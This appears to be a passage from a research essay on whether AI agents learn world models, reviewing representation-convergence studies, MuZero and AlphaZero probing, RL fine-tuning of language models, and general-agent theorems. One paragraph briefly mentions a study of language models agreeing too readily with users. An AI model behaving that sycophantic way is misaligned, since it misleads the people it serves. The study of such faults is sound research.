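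The physical argument convincingly rules out summaries that fail for every agent, but it is weaker evidence that agents will agree on which of the workable summaries to use. In the house example, the room, the dish and the vase are all easy to observe and useful for prediction, but which of them the robot can ignore depends on its reward.

### Evidence from trained networks

Children learn a word like "apple" from one or two examples, which suggests that they already have a suitable concept to attach it to. Wentworth cites this as evidence for natural abstractions, but people have similar brains and needs as well as a shared world, and any of these could explain why their concepts match. The human chess concepts found in AlphaZero are also limited as evidence that learners with different goals converge, because AlphaZero and human players both try to win.

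The most discussed evidence comes from comparisons between neural networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive.

To compare two networks, they check which inputs each one encodes similarly. For each image, they list the 10 other images with the nearest encodings in each network, then count how many appear on both lists. If the lists share two images on average, the score is 0.2. To compare a vision model with a language model, they match the vision model's lists of images against the language model's lists of the corresponding captions.

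Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks were more alike than those that performed poorly. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models better. But the highest score between vision and language models was only 0.16, which means they shared fewer than two neighbours out of 10. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

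Later work gives reasons to read even these scores cautiously. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can look more similar by chance. On some measures, the expected score of two unrelated encodings rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, one from each network, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

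Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the inputs, so that images no longer match their captions, and measuring how high the score still is. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured agreement on neighbours in much larger collections. Agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, while agreement between models for the same type of input stayed stable. In a small collection, the nearest match to a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest matches may be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's are captions about the same make.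 The two models therefore share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent, stronger language models no longer showed the earlier rise in alignment.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and representational similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure. There is fairly good evidence for broad agreement, but not for a single shared representation.

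### Did the objectives really differ?

The 78 vision models differed in architecture, data and objective, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the objective. Koepke and colleagues mainly tested the effect of the type of input. Their main vision and language models do have different training losses, but both losses reward a broad description of varied data, unlike a narrow reward such as one for keeping a single dish clean.

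Some comparisons use networks trained on different objectives. Huh and colleagues cite work by Bansal and colleagues on model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer. Networks trained with and without human labels were closely compatible, which favours convergence. Huh and colleagues also report evidence against convergence. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, aligned less well with language models after further training on the narrower task of classifying images.

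Two networks may represent one set of images similarly and another set differently. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective was a crucial factor in how consistent these similarities were across datasets. So a high similarity score on a single dataset doesn't show that the objective makes no difference.

The theory behind the platonic hypothesis also covers a limited range of objectives. Huh and colleagues analyse contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations paired at random. Under idealised conditions, the similarity of two encodings becomes

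$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + \text{constant}$$

If two events each have a probability of 0.1 and occur together with a probability of 0.05, they occur together five times as often as they would if they were independent, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.6. The ratio is the same whether the learner sees pictures or reads descriptions, as long as each observation completely identifies the event. The proof therefore covers learners that have different senses but the same objective.

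Even a modest change of objective can alter the distances a learner places between inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) analyses an idealised case in which two learners have different contrastive objectives. With enough data, they rank the distances in the same order but don't learn the same distances. For example, one might place three pairs of inputs at distances of 1, 2 and 3, and the other at 1, 4 and 9. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise concludes that relations between inputs converge but exact geometry doesn't.

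Huh and colleagues' main argument about goals is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have less room to differ. The house example follows this pattern, since each added reward rules out some ways of merging states. But two agents with long lists of different tasks could each have few usable representations and still have none in common. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) adds the missing condition that the tasks must together cover the data's whole underlying structure. Huh and colleagues themselves expect special-purpose systems might not converge, because a narrow task may allow shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

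They also note that researchers often design AI systems to imitate human reasoning and choose methods that suit the available hardware. Some of the similarity may therefore come from how people build networks, much as *Abstractions are not Natural* would predict. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to consider the tasks a system uses them for. Similar training doesn't always produce convergence. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which networks with the same architecture and order of training data learned different representations of a mathematical task.

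Almost all of this evidence concerns networks that describe images or text rather than agents that act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026) says that little work has extended the hypothesis to models that predict the results of actions, and it investigates whether training such models for accurate prediction makes them alike. But these models still share an objective, so a direct test of the claim about goals would have to give otherwise identical agents different rewards and compare what they learn.

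## What agents trained on one reward actually represent

The theorems on bisimulation and value equivalence establish what an agent can leave out without earning less, but not what a trained neural network actually leaves out. The network might lose information that its reward requires, keep information that its reward doesn't require, or both. For example, a MuZero robot with the dish reward might mispredict what happens when it washes in the hall and still keep track of the vase.

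### How accurate is MuZero's model?

He et al. tested whether MuZero learns a model that predicts values correctly. They trained 30 agents on CartPole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, all deterministic environments. They then compared the discounted reward the model predicted for the next few steps with the reward the same actions earned in the real environment.

The model should be most accurate for the agent's own behaviour, which produced the training data. For this behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew with the horizon. The horizons in these tests were no longer than those used to train MuZero, which were 10 steps in CartPole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Across 50 steps, the errors were much larger.

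He and colleagues next checked every possible sequence of eight actions in CartPole and of four actions in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern seemed to grow stronger with training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became more predictable. In CartPole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies that the same agent followed later. These errors limit planning, because a search can't pick out a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

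One study tested how much MuZero's model contributes to planning by removing the value network from the search and estimating values by random play inside the model instead. Without guidance from the learned policy, the search worked to some extent in CartPole, though much less well than a search with the true rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance and enough simulations, it improved on the learned policy in CartPole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

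The house example suggests why guidance helps. A robot trained on the dish reward rushes out of the hall when the dish is dirty, so it has little experience of washing there. If its model wrongly predicts that washing in the hall cleans the dish, then washing is worth 9 in the model and rushing only 8.1. An unguided search tries all the actions and picks washing, which earns the real robot nothing. A guided search spends most of its simulations on rushing and may never encounter the error. In CartPole, He and colleagues found this effect. Guided searches stayed closer to the learned policy and had smaller value errors.

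A value-based loss therefore doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. MuZero's model is roughly right for the behaviour it was trained on, but optimal planning is only guaranteed if the model gives the right value for every deterministic policy. He et al. speculate that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a more powerful way to represent values and policies, and less by helping it find new plans. They limit their conclusions to plain MuZero, without the extra losses that its successors use.

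### Planning with an inaccurate model

*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain how MuZero plays so well despite these errors. The researchers trained MuZero on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, and on three Atari games. They added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images or board positions. The decoded images and positions became blurrier the further ahead the model predicted. This happened sooner in the Atari games, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Pong.

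In Gomoku, MuZero's search included impossible futures, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after the game had ended. Its predicted values remained accurate for about ten moves past the end, so MuZero can get the right value from a position that could never occur.

Averaging also reduces the effect of these errors, because the search scores an action by the average of many value estimates, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive predictions had much smaller errors than single predictions. In Pong, the errors stayed within a limited range, but averaging made no difference, which suggests that they were mostly in the same direction.

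More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but performance in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues argue that the search can still find the best action if the average error shrinks towards zero, which they assume based on the measured trends. The learned policy also guided their searches, so their results are compatible with the failures He and colleagues found without that guidance.

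### What a probe can show

To find out whether a network keeps more than its reward requires, researchers often use probes. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to read some fact from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Suppose the cleaning robot sees the house through a camera and learns from the dish reward, and a probe then reads the condition of the vase from its hidden state with 90% accuracy. This could mean several things:

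- The vase is visible in the image, so even an untrained network might pass on enough of the image for the probe to work. One has to run the same probe on the raw image and on an untrained network.
- The probe may be reading something else. The robot often breaks the vase on its way to wash the dish. If the vase is broken in 90% of the recorded states with a clean dish and whole in 90% of those with a dirty one, then a hidden state that contains only the condition of the dish gives the same 90% accuracy.
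- The hidden state may contain the vase without any effect on what the robot does. To test this, one has to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

A failed probe is inconclusive too, because the network may hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and its only reward was the result of each game. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) ran positions from human games through this network at many stages of its training and trained probes on each of its 20 layers. They trained the probes to predict the components of the evaluation function in Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and 116 other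 concepts, such as forks and pins. For comparison, they also trained probes on the raw board, and others to predict random targets.

Probes could read many chess concepts more accurately from the network than from the raw board. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe on the tenth layer explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and their accuracy rose from layer to layer. This suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead without any search. A second training run gave similar results.

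Probes for other concepts, including threats and the balance of material, did best in early layers of the trained network and much worse in later ones. Either the network uses this information to work out a move and then discards it, or the later layers encode it in a more complex way. A few concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, were hard to read from any layer. Conversely, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) identifies concepts in AlphaZero that are new compared with human games.

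McGrath and colleagues caution that their probes measure correlation, so a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. Their findings are still good evidence that a network trained only on game outcomes represents far more than a single number for each position.

However, threats and pins help to decide who wins, so representing them isn't evidence that the network keeps more than its reward requires. A state abstraction specifies which situations to merge, but a network also has to work out which class a situation belongs to, and that can require many intermediate facts. For example, a robot has to find a dish in its camera image before it can tell whether the dish is clean, even though the three dish classes don't depend on the dish's position in the image. Chess is also a poor test for surplus information, because almost everything on the board can affect the result.

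### Plans in a model-free agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, went further by changing the activations. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so thinking ahead helps. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries activations from one step to the next. It learned from reward alone and has no explicit world model or built-in search.

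Probes were trained to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent will next enter it, and whether and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move.

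Bush and colleagues then built puzzles with a short and a long solution. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and a direction pointing along the long route to one other square. If the activations really serve as a plan, the agent should now solve the puzzle the long way. As a control, they used directions from untrained probes:

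| Layer | Agent takes longer path: trained probe | Untrained probe | Box takes longer route: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The agent's behaviour therefore depends on these activations. During training, the plans also became readable at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

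This is strong evidence that reward alone can produce an implicit world model, at least of the parts of the world the agent acts on. But representing plans helps the agent solve puzzles, just as representing threats helps in chess, so neither goes beyond what the task rewards. Neither study tested whether a network keeps a fact that makes no difference to its reward, such as the vase in the dish robot example.

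### Does the training loss matter?

Training with another loss might make a network represent the vase even if reward doesn't. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, orders world models by how much information their training requires them to keep. Models that reconstruct images are at one end, models that predict their own encodings are in the middle, and value-equivalent models are near the other end. Kim argues that a representation should be judged by whether it preserves what its use requires, not by how much it preserves. For example, a model that predicts observations accurately may still be inadequate for control if the reward depends on a distinction that the observations don't reveal. The paper is conceptual and includes no new experiments.

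In 2025 experiments by Luo and colleagues and by Voelcker and colleagues, agents that used self-prediction scored higher than agents that relied on rewards and values alone, but the scores don't measure what information the networks kept.

Guei and colleagues made a direct comparison for reconstruction. They trained MuZero with and without the decoder loss and left the other settings unchanged:

| Game | Measure | Without reconstruction | With reconstruction |
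|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9) | Elo rating | 1,000 | 1,089 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| Breakout | Average score | 383 | 359 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Average score | 3,733 | 4,529 |
| Pong | Average score | 20.07 | 19.65 |

There is no consistent winner. An 89-point Elo advantage means winning about 62% of games, but ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend when Guei and colleagues varied the strength of the extra losses in Go. In Breakout, adding the self-prediction loss made the decoded images much clearer, which suggests that it changes what the hidden state contains, or at least how easily a decoder can read it.

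These networks can't show what a value-based loss alone would keep, because the decoder loss also trained the hidden states to contain the image. A cleaner method is to train the agent, freeze it, and then train a decoder, so that reconstruction serves only as a measurement. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) similarly argues that reconstructing every pixel shouldn't be the goal of a world model, but that reconstruction quality helps trace what a compressed representation has lost.

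### Reinforcement learning on pretrained language models

A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict a huge variety of text, which gives it a broad representation before it receives any reward. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Such a model is like a cleaning robot that learned to predict everything in the house, including the vase, before it received the dish reward. Training on that reward might remove the robot's representation of the vase, or leave it intact but unused.

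Studies conflict on whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can do. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites work finding that it only makes a model favour solutions the model could already produce, and may even shrink the range of problems it can solve. It also cites work finding that longer training extends that range. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links success to whether the original model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of 16 attempts will be right 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%, so there is almost never a right attempt to reward.

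Studies of the models' internals mostly point towards a change of use. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions. They then described the activations of the original and trained models with a common list of features. If a feature has strength $o$ in the original model and $t$ in the trained one, the ratio

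$$\frac{t}{o + t}$$

is 0.5 for a feature that both share equally, close to 1 for a new feature and close to 0 for one that training has removed. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training. But supervised fine-tuning produced many features near the extremes, while reinforcement learning produced few. On a test of science questions, the original version of the smaller model scored 78.5%, the fine-tuned copy 51.8% and the reinforcement-learning copy 89.5%.

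Shi and colleagues also picked out the features that were more active when the reinforcement-learning copy succeeded and the original failed, 50 in the smaller model and 16 in a larger one. Amplifying these features in the original models corrected between 12.5% and 55.6% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and the test. Shi and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the knowledge but didn't use it.

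That conclusion needs a stronger control. The original model had answered all these questions wrong, so any disturbance could only help. With four options, switching at random from a wrong answer gives the right one a third of the time, and several of the gains were about that large. The main results don't include a control with randomly chosen features, like the one Bush and colleagues used. The comparison of feature strengths doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence.

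Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*. They studied two faults, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing too readily with the user. For each fault, they found a small set of activation directions associated with it and measured how far training rotated them. Their measure is the average squared cosine of the angles between the old and new directions, so a 10° rotation gives 0.97 and a 60° rotation gives 0.25. Supervised fine-tuning changed the directions substantially. Reward-based training mostly left them in place but changed how often the model's activations entered the region they span or how strongly that region affected the output.

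The changes to the weights are also simple. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports that a rank-one approximation of the weight changes, the simplest kind of matrix change, preserves most of the improvement in mathematics. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), the rest of the change helps maintain the model's other abilities. A rank-one change can still be harmful, because it is enough to erase the vase from the activations if a single direction encodes it.

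The main evidence for narrowing comes from Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They measured the effective number of dimensions that a model's activations use,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$. Four directions with equal variance give 4. If one direction has 97% of the variance and the other three have 1% each, the result is about 1.2. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered this number and made the model's answers less diverse, while supervised fine-tuning raised it.

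But a direction with little variance can still carry a lot of information, as Li and colleagues' own tests on pretrained models show. One model answered 97% of a set of science questions correctly. It scored 15.5% when they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, and 96.6% when they removed only those ten. So a lower effective dimension doesn't show that a model has lost information. Zhang, Hao and colleagues even found stronger and more varied activity inside models after reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, 2025).

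On balance, reinforcement learning seems to narrow what these models produce more than what they represent. This is weak evidence about agents trained on a single reward from the start, because the language models already had broad representations and the reward put no clear pressure on the models to discard them.

### An experiment that would decide the question

The direct test is to train otherwise identical networks on the same recorded experience with different rewards. In the house, one robot would get the dish reward and the other the vase reward. If each robot collected its own experience instead, the one with the vase reward would learn not to rush and would see few broken vases. Researchers would then freeze both networks and probe each for the dish and the vase, using test images in which the two vary independently.

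If reward determines what a network keeps, the vase should be harder to read from the dish robot's network than from the vase robot's, and the reverse should hold for the dish. If both are equally easy to read from either network, and easier than from an untrained one, then the networks keep information that their rewards don't require. The result may depend on size because a large network has room for information it doesn't use, so the experiment should include networks too small to keep everything. Repeating it with self-prediction and reconstruction losses would show how much of the difference comes from the loss.

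Since a linear probe can miss information, a second test is to switch the rewards and measure how much new experience each robot needs. A dish robot whose hidden state still encodes whether the vase is broken should learn the vase reward quickly, even if its earlier layers stay frozen. If those layers have merged whole and broken vases, training on top of them cannot separate the two. The same method would work for language models. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained model on different rewards, then test each copy for facts that its own reward never required.

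## How many goals it takes to force a complete model of the world

A robot with only the dish reward can ignore the vase, but a robot that has to achieve any goal its owner might set in the house can't. At some point between one goal and all of them, an agent can no longer leave things out of its model. Several theorems address where that point lies by deriving what an agent must know from what it can do.

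### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator, such as a thermostat, acts to keep some outcome steady. In their setup, it observes the state $S$ of a system and chooses a response $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator minimises the entropy of $Z$, making it as predictable as possible. For example, the condition of a vase has an entropy of 1 bit if the vase is whole half the time and 0 if it is always whole.

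Conant and Ashby proved that a good regulator without needless complexity always gives the same response to the same state. If it sometimes gave two responses with different outcomes, it could make $Z$ more predictable by always choosing the one with the more common outcome. If both responses had the same outcome, varying them would only add complexity.

They then called this fixed rule from states to responses a model of the system, even though the responses may contain no information about the system. Suppose $S$ and $R$ can each be 0 or 1, and $Z$ is 0 whenever they match. A regulator that copies the system keeps $Z$ at 0, and its responses track the system. If instead $Z$ equals $R$ whatever the system does, a regulator that always responds with 0 is perfect, and it counts as a model too. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dismiss the theorem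 as evidence for world models because a constant rule can satisfy it.

The theorem has other gaps. The regulator observes the state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. Predictable outcomes can also be bad. A robot that always breaks a vase makes the vase's condition perfectly predictable. And the theorem covers only good regulators without needless complexity, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*.

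Virgo and colleagues offer a version of the theorem that does cover every good regulator. They call an agent a good regulator if, from suitable starting points, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. An observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives new input. But these beliefs may be trivial. For example, if a robot only ever washes, a vase that starts whole stays whole, so an observer can credit the robot with a permanent belief that the vase is whole. Another observer could interpret the same robot differently. Because the theorem covers even regulators with very simple jobs, it can't guarantee much of a model.

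### Not knowing which game comes next

Wentworth proposed a different repair in 2021, which makes the job harder. The agent first receives some observations about a system. It then has to compress them into a summary, and only afterwards does it learn which game it will play. When it acts, it has only the summary and the rules of the game. Wentworth assumes that:

- the agent plays every game optimally, and there is only one optimal way to play;
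- the summary contains no more information than this requires;
- the games are varied enough that, if two observations leave different probabilities for the state of the system, the best action differs in at least one game.

The summary must then be equivalent to the posterior, the probability of each system state given the observations. The smallest summary merges observations that lead to the same posterior, because the same actions are then best in every game. It has to keep observations with different posteriors apart, since different actions are best for them in some game.

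For example, suppose the robot sees the vase through a dirty camera. It must later choose between a guaranteed reward of $t$ and a bet that pays 1 if the vase is whole. The probability that the vase is whole is 0.7 after one image and 0.8 after another. If $t$ is always 0.5, the robot should bet in both cases, so it can merge the two images. If $t$ might be 0.75, it should bet only after the second image, so it has to remember which one it saw.

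A single value of $t$ requires only two summaries, "bet" and "don't bet". Three values, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, require four. The robot has to keep the exact probability only if a possible value of $t$ lies between any two probabilities that its observations could produce. The number of games needed therefore depends on how many different probabilities the observations can produce.

This result also requires the limit on memory. An agent with unlimited memory could store the raw images and compute nothing until it learned the game. It would have all the information it needed, but not in the form of a posterior.

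### Reading transition probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment, assuming only that the agent is reasonably good at a wide range of goals. The agent does not need to play perfectly or have a small memory.

The environment is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The house fails the last condition because a broken vase stays broken and a clean dish stays clean. We fix this by giving the robot a fourth action, "call", which brings its owner to replace the vase and dirty the dish.

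The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. Such goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. "Get to the kitchen, then have a clean dish at the next step, then return to the hall" has a depth of 3. A goal can also be to complete any one of several sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent must succeed at least 54% of the time at a goal that an optimal agent would achieve 60% of the time.

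To find out how likely action $a$ is to lead from state $s$ to state $s'$, Richens and colleagues set the agent a series of either-or goals:

1. Choose two actions to serve as labels, such as wash and call.
2. Give the agent a choice. It can start with wash, then try $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N$ times and reach $s'$ at most $k$ times. Or it can start with call, then make the same $N$ attempts and reach $s'$ more than $k$ times.
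3. See which action it takes first, since this commits it to one of the two.
4. Repeat for different values of $k$, and find the smallest $k$ for which it chooses "at most $k$".

Suppose $a$ is walking from the hall to the kitchen, which succeeds with probability 0.8, and $N = 25$. An optimal agent chooses whichever alternative is more likely:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ successes | Optimal choice |
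|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.22 | 0.78 | More than 18 |
| 19 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than 19 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.42 | At most 20 |
| 21 | 0.77 | 0.23 | At most 21 |

The choice switches at 20, so the estimated probability is 20/25, or 0.8. The switch always comes at the median number of successes, which is close to $N$ times the probability.

Less competent agents may switch early or late. With $\delta = 0.5$, an agent may choose an alternative that is as little as half as likely as the better one. It could therefore switch at 19, 20 or 21, which gives an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84.

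Each attempt adds two goals to the sequence, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result. With the first action, 25 attempts make a depth of 51. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, then

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $p = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0$, the bound is 0.1. Halving the bound requires a depth of $n = 201$. An agent that maintains a failure rate of $\delta = 0.9$ up to a depth of $n = 501$ must also know the probability to within 0.1. So an agent that usually fails can still be forced to have an accurate model, as long as its failure rate stays below 1 for very long sequences.

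The agent needs to be competent only at the either-or goals, not at every goal of depth 51. With the fourth action, the house has 256 combinations of state, action and next state, and each has 25 goals, one for each $k$ from 0 to 24. If the failure rate is zero, competence at these 6,400 goals is enough to determine every transition probability to within 0.1. An experimenter who halves the range of $k$ each time needs to try only five of the 25 goals for each combination.

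The bound is least informative about rare events, even though a rare accident may be the most important thing for an agent to know about. Suppose that walking breaks the vase once in a hundred times. The chance of no breakages in 25 attempts is 78%, so an optimal agent chooses "at most 0", as it would if walking never broke the vase. Its choices would start to differ only at 69 attempts, a depth of 139.

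### Immediate goals need no model

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent with only immediate goals needs no model. If the robot's goal is to be in the kitchen at the next step, it should rush. This choice shows that rushing is at least as likely to work as walking, but not how likely either is. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices cannot rule out any value for a given probability.

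An agent with longer goals has to compare many combinations of events, and the results of enough comparisons determine the probabilities. Similarly, only the true model satisfies one-step value equivalence when there are enough policies and functions to match.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan, or where in the network they are. Developers also don't have to build in a model or train one explicitly. Forward-backward agents, for example, learn visit counts instead of a model, but exact visit counts also determine the transition probabilities.

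The goals in the proof are also very close to direct questions about probabilities. An agent that can correctly judge, for every transition and every threshold, whether 20 or more successes in 25 attempts are likely obviously knows a lot about those transitions. It is more surprising that the result holds even when the agent's judgement is quite poor. The theorem would be more informative about real agents if it started from goals that people actually give them. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient.

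### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, between 500 and 10,000 steps long, and trained ten agents for each length. They used a simpler version of the method, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities:

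| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still worked, which suggests that good average performance is enough in practice.

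The errors level off as the goals get deeper, probably because what the agents had learned was itself imperfect. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 attempts typically gives an error of about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error that remains. The method therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

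However, these agents had explicit models, which they learned from the data and used to plan. The extraction method used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of the method, but it isn't evidence that an agent without a built-in model would learn one.

### Agents that randomise or can't see

The original proof covers only deterministic agents. An agent that chooses at random might not need to learn the probabilities, because it could toss a coin between the two alternatives. Their chances of success add up to 1, so the coin toss succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best choice. Its failure rate relative to the best choice is then at most 0.5, and its choices give no information about the probabilities.

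*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that this is the only obstacle. Any randomising agent with a failure rate below 0.5 must also have a model, though the guarantee is weaker. For a probability of 0.5 and 25 attempts, the bound on the error is about 0.18 for an optimal agent and 0.28 for one with a failure rate of 0.4, compared with 0.1 and 0.13 in the original bounds for deterministic agents.

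Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The original goals combine a huge number of sequences, because 20 successes and five failures can occur in many orders. The new ones combine only two sequences. For example, the robot might have to choose between failing at its next walk and succeeding at its next seven. The chances are 0.2 and about 0.21, so it should choose the seven successes. If the choice is between one failure and eight successes, it should choose the failure, because the chance of eight successes is about 0.17. These two choices alone show that the probability of a successful walk lies between 0.797 and 0.812.

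The theorem also holds for agents that see only part of the state, or none of it. The proof doesn't depend on how the robot became competent, so it doesn't matter that a blind robot can't learn how the house works by looking around. The proof assumes that the robot does well at goals about the true state of the house, and a robot can't choose well between those goals without information about the true probabilities. After the first choice, it can act at random and will eventually have walked from the hall 25 times, even if it never knows where it is.

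Cifuentes points out two ways this result depends on the choice of goals. The goals have no time limit, and the theorem might fail if agents also had to be quick. More importantly, the goals refer to the true states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, a robot that always received the same observation could be optimal without knowing anything about the house.

### Partial models from restricted tasks

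Few agents are competent at every task their environment allows. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents whose tasks involve only some of the available actions. An affordance is a pair of a state and an action in which the action is likely to do what the agent intends. For a robot arm, picking up a block is an affordance when the block is within reach and has nothing on top of it. The theorem shows that an agent that performs well on long tasks built from its affordances must have an accurate model of those state-action pairs, but not that it must model any others.

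The guarantee allows for an agent that is occasionally suboptimal. Suppose the agent is optimal on 99% of tasks up to a depth of 100, and its failures are independent of one another. Then the chance that a given probability in the partial model is off by more than 0.1 is below 0.05%.

Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models are useful for planning. A language model predicted what would happen as a simulated robot arm moved blocks close together. One version of the search considered every action, and the other considered only actions the language model had first listed as possible. With three blocks, the full search found no reward within its limit of four simulations, while the restricted search needed 2.75 on average. The behaviour resulting from the restricted search also scored higher with five blocks (1.56 against 0.79) and with seven (0.21 against −0.84). These results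 come from only four runs each, and they show the benefit of searching fewer actions but don't test the theorem.

### Good on average

A guarantee for every goal is a demanding requirement for a real agent, as the 20-state experiment showed. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaces this requirement with average regret over a set of tasks and allows the agent to randomise.

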